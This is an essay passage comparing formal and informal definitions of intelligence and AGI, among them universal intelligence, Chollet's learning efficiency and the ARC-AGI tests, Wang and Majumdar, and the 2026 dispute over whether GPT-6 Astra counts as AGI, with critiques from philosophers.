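A researcher who finds a 40-bit program that produces an environment knows that the environment's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 40 bits. To show that it is exactly 40, the researcher would have to run all the shorter programs and check that none of them produces the environment. Some of those programs never stop, and no general procedure can identify all the ones that won't, so the researcher may never learn whether the complexity is lower. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

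Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no regularities, though nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good reason not to demand that every definition be easy to apply. But the definition of randomness hardly depends on any arbitrary choice, whereas universal intelligence depends a great deal on the choice of reference machine.

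Suppose the toy case used a second machine, on which the one-bit program "0" starts a game of chess and any program beginning with "1" runs the rest of its bits on the original machine. Chess now takes one bit, while the two button environments take four and six. The chess program's score rises to 0.5 and the learner's falls to about 0.06, so their ranking reverses. Both machines can run every program. Switching between them changes no environment's complexity by more than 11 bits, but 11 bits change a weight by a factor of 2,048.

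Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can be arbitrarily large. One of their constructions gives nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built with these weights follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and therefore never learns whether departing would actually end its rewards.

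An AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the weights come from another. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to devise, is "entirely subjective".

The proof relies on contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural, so it does not show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real agents differently. But "natural" is hard to define. One could require the machine to have a short description on some other machine, but then someone has to choose that other machine. Leike and Hutter also discuss an attempt to find natural machines by calculating how easily universal machines can simulate one another. The attempt failed because the calculation has no stable answer.

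### Approximations

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generate programs at random and use each one as an environment, so they don't have to calculate complexity. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs come up more often without explicit weighting. Legg and Veness discard any program that takes too long, including those that would never stop.

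Their reference machine runs a tiny programming language, to which they added an instruction for producing random symbols. They tested several learning algorithms, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In long trials the ranking was as they expected, with a random agent at the bottom and a computable approximation of AIXI at the top. The approximation lost its lead in shorter trials, apparently because it learned slowly. Small changes to the machine, such as using more symbols, made little difference to the results.

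Legg and Veness call this a single data point. Variants of one small language are far more alike than, say, a language built around lists and one built around logical rules. They point out that a reference machine built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists. Choosing a reference machine therefore means choosing which tasks matter.

That choice is more explicit in other approximations. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) restricts the environments to games and replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. This sum can be calculated, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they weighted each of their ten domains at 10%.

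Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the reference machine. Language models contain a great deal of human culture, so "the kings and queens of England" can serve as a short program for a long list. He measures a problem's difficulty as the sum of two quantities: the length in bits of the shortest hint that leads the model to the answer, and the logarithm of the number of steps the model then needs. Wording to which the model assigns a higher probability takes fewer bits. Counting the steps makes the measure computable, though in practice he can only search for good hints and use the shortest he finds.

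His test consists of sequences to continue. One example, which begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, lists the first letter of each chemical element's symbol in order. He rejects sequences with two equally simple continuations. After a, b, b, c, c, for instance, the next letter could be c, if each letter appears once more than the one before, or d, if every letter after a appears twice.

Of 151 sequences, 51 passed all the checks with a reference model of 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Hernández-Orallo gave them to 12 language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. The higher a sequence's calculated difficulty, the less often the models solved it, with a correlation of −0.79. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 12, the estimated success rate fell below one third at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest sequence had a difficulty of 380 bits. Researchers can therefore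 use a small model to help set questions that a much stronger one usually gets wrong.

The difficulty ratings still depend on the reference model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, only 32 sequences passed, and many ratings were higher. The sequences are also in English and draw mostly on Western culture. Hernández-Orallo gets a score that can be calculated, but gives up the independence from human culture that Legg and Hutter wanted.

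### Chollet: intelligence as efficient learning

An agent could earn a high universal intelligence score without working anything out. Leike and Hutter note that if later rewards count for little, a program could store AIXI's early moves in a table and copy them.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected more broadly in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can produce almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or giving the system enough practice. That skill may reflect only the work they put in. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had.

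His full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training. For a single task and a single course of training, leaving out a weight for the task's importance, it comes down to

$$\text{intelligence}=\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the training covered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had before training. Experience is the relevant new information it received during training, so repeating a lesson it has already learned adds nothing. If two systems start with the same knowledge, and one plays a game well after 50 rounds while the other needs 5,000 informative ones, the first is more intelligent at that game. Universal intelligence also rewards fast learning, since a slow learner collects less reward, but it deducts nothing for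 what the agent already knew.

Chollet expressed these quantities in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. He thought that a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, so he did not try to cover every computable one. He also thought that a fair comparison with people should use tasks people can do and give the machine similar basic knowledge at the start. Applying the formula therefore involves a human reference point, although the formula itself does not mention humans.

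### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's paper introduced a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which limits the advantage of specialized knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, which limits how much the solver can rely on experience.

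ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. When Chollet and colleagues described it in *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar interactive environments, much like simple video games. According to the AGI Society, an agent receives no instructions in words and has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan its actions. When the test came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve every environment and that frontier models scored under 1%.

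Scores rose quickly. The September results in this table come from the AGI Society, and the November results come from Mowshowitz's article on Astra and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

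The standard setup connects every company's model to the games with the same software, so its scores are the fairer basis for comparing models from different companies. The adapted setup uses software made for OpenAI's models, which preserves a model's internal reasoning between requests. In a game that takes many moves to understand, a model that loses its reasoning has to work things out again. The adapted score is a better guide to what OpenAI's model can do with software designed for it. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with Claude Fable 5.2's 79% would therefore be a mistake, and Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead on the standard setup.

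ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier tests were, because it scores agents partly on how many actions they need. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, so by this measure it learned most of the games more efficiently than a typical person.

But the number of actions measures only the experience an agent gets during the test. Chollet's formula also divides by what the system knew beforehand and what it learned in training, and no ARC-AGI score does that. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would get full credit for a quick win, though under Chollet's definition it should get less. Hernández-Orallo says Chollet's formalism "plays no operative role in the test", since people design most of the items by hand and use human performance to set their difficulty. ARC Prize warns against treating a near-perfect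 score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

### Wang: adapting with too little knowledge and time

Legg and Hutter put no limit on an agent's computing power. They think efficiency is separate from intelligence, and argue that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Wang disagrees, because all the intelligence tests he knows of have a time limit, and because people do not usually think it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best, which is more or less what AIXI does.

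Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. He gives no formula, but he states three conditions under which an intelligent system has to work. The system is finite, so it has to manage roughly fixed processing speed and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value the longer they take. It is open, so the tasks and information it receives can have any content, including information that contradicts its existing beliefs.

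Wang defines adapting as using past experience to deal with new situations. This depends on the attempt rather than the result, so a sensible adjustment is adaptive even if it makes things worse because the future turns out to be unlike the past. Legg and Hutter make a similar point with an example. A stranger gives you $10 each time you answer "yes", but will shoot you if you say it on the 13th round. You don't know this, so "yes" is still the intelligent answer on that round.

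Wang treats a fixed ability, however impressive, as the opposite of intelligence. He calls it "instinct" in animals and "computation" in computers. A chess program that never improves has no intelligence by his definition or by Schank's. A fixed system may still be the better choice in a stable environment, because it is simpler and more efficient.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accept much of this but think success at tasks should count for more. They describe two kinds of agent that Wang's definition seems to leave out. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it hardly ever runs short of either. Their example is the honeybee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarization of light and a record of its own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does one difficult thing superbly but copes badly with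 anything unexpected, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or dress himself.

The bee is the weaker example, because Wang could reply that its navigation is largely instinct, and whether instinct can be intelligent is the point in dispute. The composer is harder to dismiss, because almost everyone would call him highly intelligent. Wang might answer that writing a new symphony is a kind of adaptation, since no fixed procedure produces one. But that would not explain why a great composer seems more intelligent than a mediocre one who adapts just as readily. The definition therefore seems to need some reference to the quality of the result. Crosby and Shevlin ask only that quality play a larger part in it, and would keep insufficient knowledge and resources at its centre.

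### Can a general procedure certify AGI?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no system is an AGI in itself. It can be one only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources such as time and memory. He defines AGI by nine conditions, including transfer of learning, robustness and the effective use of tools. The most basic is breadth. In slightly simplified notation, an agent $A$ has breadth if

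$$\Pr_{\tau\sim D}\big(S(\tau,A;B)\ge\theta\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

This means that, on a task $\tau$ drawn at random from the distribution $D$, the agent has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of achieving a score $S$ of at least $\theta$ within the budget $B$. The maximum allowed failure rate is $\delta$.

Majumdar's first theorem is that an agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. He assumes that the agent does better on some tasks than on others, and that the pass mark lies between its good and bad scores. He compares a distribution containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly. This shows that a claim of AGI has to specify a distribution. But nobody would call a system general for passing a one-task test, and the theorem does not show that the verdict would differ between two broad, reasonable distributions.

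He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy an agent's status as an AGI. He proves only that if the agent fails at least one task, then for any size above the tolerated failure rate, some shift of that size makes it fail the breadth condition. Suppose the definition tolerates 5% failures and an agent fails 2% of the time. Replacing 6% of the tasks with ones it can't do raises its failure rate to about 8%, so it no longer qualifies. Replacing 1% raises the rate only to about 3%, so the agent still qualifies. His theorem on robustness has a similar gap, because the proof works only if the definition tolerates no failures.

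Majumdar claims that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI from its description. He relies on Rice's theorem, which applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends on what programs do and not on how they are written. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. For example, a program could first run an unrelated calculation and then behave like an AGI. It would be an AGI only if the calculation finished, so a perfect AGI detector could be used to determine whether any given calculation ever finishes, which no algorithm can do.

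But Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget, whereas Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever. If the budget sets a time limit, a tester can run the agent on a task and stop when the time is up, so every trial has a definite outcome. With a finite list of tasks, the tester could in principle try them all, even if this might take longer than the age of the universe. Majumdar does not explain in his proof why Rice's theorem should still apply to agents with a budget. His further conclusion, that an AI could not certify that it or its successor is an AGI, has the same weakness.

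Even without a budget, the theorem would rule out only a procedure that judges every possible program correctly. One could still prove something about a particular program or get strong statistical evidence from a test. If a system succeeds on all of 1,000 tasks drawn independently at random from a stated distribution, one can be more than 99% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 200 tasks from that distribution.

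## Why definitions disagree about the same system

In September 2026 two technology executives said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some researchers thought it had not, and at least one thought it had arrived years earlier, even though the executives and researchers mostly agreed about what the model could do.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows how far verdicts on the same evidence can differ. J. E. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against six approaches to defining AGI. Only the approach based on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues and Chollet's learning efficiency did not. The economic approach gave no answer without data on whether machines were replacing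 workers, and the sixth does not treat AGI as a yes-or-no question. Systems have improved a great deal since then, so some of these verdicts may have changed, but as Aguilera Briones points out, the levels, the battery and learning efficiency measure three different quantities.

### One word for several dimensions

"AGI" covers several properties that can vary separately. The most familiar are breadth and level, and level depends partly on how often a system has to succeed. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours at 50% reliability but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Someone who wants a research assistant to try long shots would rate Astra more highly than someone who wants a bookkeeper.

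Definitions also differ on whether a system must keep learning. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, whereas current models rely on written notes. Brockman replied that the important thing is that the system adapts to its user's needs, and that where it stores its memories, in the network or in a scratchpad, is a detail. This is reasonable if the notes let the system adapt. Astra has a shortcoming even by Brockman's standard. While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, it invented a compact notation for keeping track of objects, rules and plans, but according to Huxiu it discarded the notation afterwards and accumulated nothing from one task to the next.

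Some definitions also require autonomy. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. A model could answer every question in a retail management exam and still run a shop this badly. Definitions also differ on whether a system needs a body. A model without one could get full marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and still not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, read literally.

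Two definitions can also use the same label for different combinations of these properties. The consultancy Forrester expects AGI to come in four stages, and its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* announced that the first, "competent AGI", was arriving. A system at this stage works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, so it needs neither much breadth nor much autonomy. DeepMind's scale requires "Competent AGI" to match the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks.

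### "Human level" has no fixed comparator

Many definitions compare machines with people. Majumdar objects that people vary in education, culture and access to tools, and that nobody has agreed on which tasks to compare or how to combine the results. OpenAI has described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, in an interview with the Australian technology magazine Information Age, asked which humans this meant, what they were supposed to be worse at, and what tools each side could use.

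Anyone who runs a test has to answer these questions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains how it set its human baseline. It tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level of each game, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. This excludes people who failed the level, so the standard is somewhat tougher than the performance of a typical member of the public. On average, Astra needed about half as many actions as the baseline.

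The comparison changes if one counts money instead of actions. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same sum would have paid for almost 1,500 human attempts.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, instead compared Astra with an eight-year-old. He told Information Age he was confident that someone could find trivial things that a child of that age can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but Astra can also do many things that no eight-year-old can. A few trivial failures therefore show a shortfall only if AGI has to match people at everything, not if it has to match a typical person at most things.

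### A word of praise

In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people disagree endlessly about some concepts, such as democracy and art, without anyone being confused. He called them essentially contested concepts. Calling a country democratic is partly praise, so people who value different things in a government will apply the word differently even when they agree about how the country works.

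Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" fits much of Gallie's account. It expresses approval, it has many components, new cases can change how people use it, and the rival parties know that others dispute their usage. He leaves open whether the rivals recognize a shared exemplar, which Gallie also requires. Humans are the obvious candidate, but Majumdar denies that human ability is general in any formal sense. Aguilera Briones concludes only that evidence about capabilities won't end the dispute by itself.

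Johnson's criticism of the OpenAI charter is a dispute of this kind. She objects that defining AGI by economically valuable work ranks productivity above care, ethical judgement and social knowledge, and she asks why economic value should set the threshold. No benchmark result could settle this, because she is asking what should be called AGI.

If people apply "AGI" according to what they value, they will keep disagreeing about whether it has arrived whatever machines can do, so their disagreement isn't evidence that it hasn't. Huxiu argues that it is, because the debate would have stopped if a machine had really reached AGI.

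### The AI effect

People often stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it, a tendency known as the AI effect. Musser writes that after each advance, including programs that won at chess and Go, and later chatbots, the field redrew the boundary between human and machine to keep the two apart.

People may have stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence partly because they wanted to keep humans special, but they also had a respectable reason. Chess had seemed a good test because human players need foresight, memory and judgement to play it well. Deep Blue won by searching an enormous number of positions, and it could do nothing but play chess. It was sensible to conclude that chess had been a poor test of general ability, just as one might drop a medical test that gave false positives.

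One way to tell an honest revision from an excuse is to check what the critic said beforehand. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it stated that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, so it was not changing its standard when it repeated this about Astra. It had also predicted that AI would keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. Astra showed that this was wrong, and ARC Prize has acknowledged it. It now plans harder tests, perhaps of open-ended innovation. A series of tests meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI has to change as the gap shrinks, but this makes it harder to say in advance which result would be enough to show that a system is AGI.

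The label "AI" came to cover more products, even as people counted fewer achievements as "real" intelligence. According to Huxiu, by about 2000 people were applying the label to spam filters and the recorded guides in shopping centres.

### When a vague boundary starts to matter

Vague words are often harmless. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared defining AGI to driving to the Bay Area, whose boundary matters only when one is near it. A driver setting out from Los Angeles doesn't need to know exactly where the region begins, because every plausible boundary lies in the same direction, but a driver ten miles from the edge may need to know more precisely.

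This helps explain why people argued so much more about the definition of AGI in 2026. Ten years earlier, no system satisfied any serious definition, so the choice made little practical difference, but Astra satisfies some definitions and not others.

The comparison with driving to the Bay Area works best when researchers share a goal. One researcher may want a machine that can replace an office's staff, and another a machine that learns a new game as quickly as a child does. They could do similar work for years before discovering that their goals differ. Defining one goal more precisely, like drawing an exact boundary around the Bay Area, would not help them.

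### Who gains from a definition

Companies that build or supply AI have an interest in when people say AGI has arrived. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared its arrival twice in 2026. According to TechSpot (2026), he first based the claim on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and later on the launch of Astra. TechSpot thought he sounded both times like someone trying to sell more chips. The two grounds differ, since a product can become popular without being especially capable.

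OpenAI's leaders have been less consistent. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Walsh agreed with Altman's description, but told Information Age that the term was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which he thought needed to achieve AGI to keep raising money. The company was then worth more than $852 billion and preparing to go public.

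Aguilera Briones compares an AI company's definition of AGI to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The standard may be good, but outsiders have reason to want someone else to check it. He also expects declarations of AGI to move company valuations. Jensen Huang's declaration apparently had little effect, since Roytburg (2026) set out to explain in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* why the market didn't react. Investors may have discounted the announcement because of who made it.

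### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered, according to Huxiu, that the term AGI no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or a spiritual idea.

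He had been more specific in the Stratechery interview, before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This is partly a prediction about what people will call AGI, which a survey could test.

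Three days after the launch, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

The AGI Society responded by comparing Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. It found that there was no generally accepted test for AGI and that nobody had evaluated Astra directly on several of the proposed dimensions. For Turing's imitation game, the only evidence it could cite came from earlier GPT models. The table below draws on its comparison and applies the main definitions to Astra as of that autumn.

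| Definition | What a system has to do | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a person in written conversation | No result; GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No result |
| Levels of AGI | Reach a set percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks | No verdict; the scale doesn't specify the tasks |
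| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | Match a well-educated adult in every domain | No result; GPT-5 scored 57% |
| DeepMind's cognitive profiles | Be compared with a sample of adults on ten faculties | No result; some faculties still lack good tests |
| Universal intelligence | Earn reward across all computable environments | Nobody can compute it |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Learn new skills quickly, given what it already knew | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the setup; no adjustment for prior knowledge |
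| Wang's definition | Adapt with too little knowledge and time | No agreed test |

The gap in the charter's row is the most surprising, because the definition is OpenAI's own. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, the company's benchmark of professional work. It did publish many other scores, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. These scores show great ability, but they don't measure how much of the economy's work Astra could do better than people.

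People can also easily credit Astra with the achievements of other systems. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. Only the formalization and verification are therefore evidence of what Astra can do, although the proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do.

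ARC Prize, whose test provided the best evidence for the AGI claims, called Astra's results "a major milestone" and meaningful progress towards generalization, but not AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve them in the standard setup, where a model has to decide for itself which notes to keep, and Astra did not manage this.

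Three researchers who spoke to Musser that month disagreed for reasons that had little to do with test scores. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, as he and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do mathematics or compose music, but he sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in these models. He also says that the range of tasks one can give them is open-ended. His standard is breadth, so a model can meet it while doing many things badly.

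Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, found that Astra did nothing for him that he couldn't do himself, though it did it faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. The first point is a weak objection to a claim of human-level ability, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel does would surely qualify. The lack of creativity is a better objection, but someone would have to specify what would show whether a system is creative, particularly since Fried reports that Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

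Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to the amount of data and computing power that current models need. He says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Such a system may be the most interesting thing to build, but no human meets this standard, so a machine could match people in every respect and still fail it.

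### The case that AGI had already arrived

The most prominent argument that AGI already existed came seven months before Astra, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by four academics from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They conceded that there is no exact threshold, but said that clear cases are enough to begin with: humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators do not.

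They first removed some requirements. According to Erika Johnson, who described the work for the University of California, a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, think as humans do or surpass them. No person is perfect or skilled in every field, so demanding either of a machine would hold it to a higher standard than people. They do require breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains.

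Instead of a single test, they proposed three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They held that the best language models had reached the first two. Very few humans reach the third, so general intelligence can't require it. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof suggests that by September at least one system was approaching the third as well.

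The argument is an inference to the best explanation. We infer that a colleague understands statistics because understanding explains her many good answers better than luck or memorization would. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, quotes Chen and colleagues as saying of both people and machines that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". The rival explanation, that language models only recombine patterns from their training data, predicts failure on new problems, and its supporters have had to keep shifting their predictions to tasks just beyond what models have achieved. The reading notes *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) quote Chen and colleagues as calling such hypotheses "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

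This is a fair complaint about a critic who keeps making new predictions after the old ones fail, but it doesn't apply to someone who never predicted that models would fail and who denies that success on the tests shows intelligence.

### Replies to the comment

One such critic, the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin, raised the old example of a look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation in a discussion on Daily Nous. The table would converse as well as a person but have no intelligence. Maudlin conceded that it would be larger than the visible universe, but said this was beside the point, because once an unintelligent system can in principle produce the right behaviour, it is an open question how large or complicated such a system has to be.

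This refutes any purely behavioural definition of intelligence, and the informal definition that Chen and colleagues start from does sound like one. It is a weaker objection to an inference to the best explanation, because nobody thinks a language model is a table of every conversation, so the table is not a competing explanation of what the model does. Maudlin added that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being the size of the universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen and colleagues disagree about.

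Maudlin's other argument is better. A shopper can usually tell by looking that an apple grew on a tree. If she learns that skilled people have spent years making imitation fruit, and that some of it may be in the shop, a quick look is no longer enough. Similarly, when a person gives intelligent answers, we know that a brain much like our own produced them, but engineers built language models from human writing so that they would produce text like ours. An inference to the best explanation should take both facts into account, and Maudlin denies that doing so is a bias against machines. A published letter in reply to the comment likewise denied that humans and language models are comparable black boxes.

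Maudlin's point shows that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence for a machine than for a person, but not that the evidence is too weak. Fake fruit passes a glance and fails when someone bites into it. A model that solves previously unsolved problems has passed a harder test than a glance, though Maudlin would still want to know how it solved them. When another reader asked whether performance alone could ever persuade him, he said no.

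Other replies concern the comment's answers to particular objections. Critics say that language models lack autonomy because they act only when a user gives them a task. Chen and colleagues accept this, but compare the models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers whenever anyone asks. They say the oracle would be intelligent even though it set itself no goals. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, wanted much more argument. He finds it plausible that general intelligence includes transferring knowledge between domains, forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. If so, the oracle would be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

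Critics also say that intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call a disembodied alien communicating by radio intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They suspect that the objection reflects anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story finds this odd because they define general intelligence by what humans can do. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, an alien that can't move lacks an ability their definition covers. Chen and colleagues could reply that the definition covers only "almost all" cognitive tasks, or that movement isn't cognitive, but both replies are about how to read the definition. Conner adds that Hawking had a body and chose his own goals, so he is a poor comparison for a brain in a vat.

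Some critics object that models need far more data than children. One reply is that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as a master who took one year. Their chess may be equally good, but under Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. The example therefore persuades only people who already measure intelligence by the skill reached.

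They also compare the models' invented facts with human false memories. One reader replied that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends and will be less sure where she is wrong, while a language model's mistakes are unpredictable. Researchers can test this by comparing models' stated confidence with how often their answers are right.

Two replies question the terms of the debate. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the comment's shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and finds the question a bigger problem than the answer. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher, questions the assumption that humans have general intelligence, which Chen and colleagues also attribute to Turing. Turing had an exact idea of a universal computing machine, but Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence. A universal machine is usually much slower than the machine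 it imitates, so if intelligence includes responding in good time, it may also be much less intelligent.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested a way to tell whether a dispute is about words. The parties stop using the disputed term and see whether they still disagree about anything.

Much of the disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel would go away if they stopped saying "AGI". Both could accept that early language models handled a very wide range of requests, often badly. They would still differ about how creative current models are. The argument over the Oracle of Delphi is almost entirely about words, because both sides agree that it answers questions and sets no goals. Much of the dispute in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, was also about words. According to Aguilera Briones,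 people largely agreed about what the model had done and argued about whether it counted as AGI.

Other disagreements would remain without the term. Walsh's claim that Astra fails at things an eight-year-old can do is about facts, and so is the claim that models can't tell when they are likely to be wrong. Whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work will also be a factual question once someone decides how to count the work. Maudlin would still disagree with Chen and colleagues about whether language models work in ways relevantly like human thought. Research on how the models work internally could help resolve that, but they also disagree about how much likeness is needed, which no experiment will settle.

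Johnson's objection to the charter fits neither category, because she and OpenAI could agree on every fact and on what each means by "AGI" and still disagree about which abilities matter most. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane says that arguments about intelligence often hide other arguments people should be having. One such argument is whether a society should value a machine mainly for its economic output.

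## The Chinese Room: whether correct answers show understanding

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that a computer could answer questions exactly as a person would and still understand none of them. Tim Maudlin later took a similar view, that performance alone could never show a machine to be intelligent.

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People conclude that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's programs could draw the same conclusion because they contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

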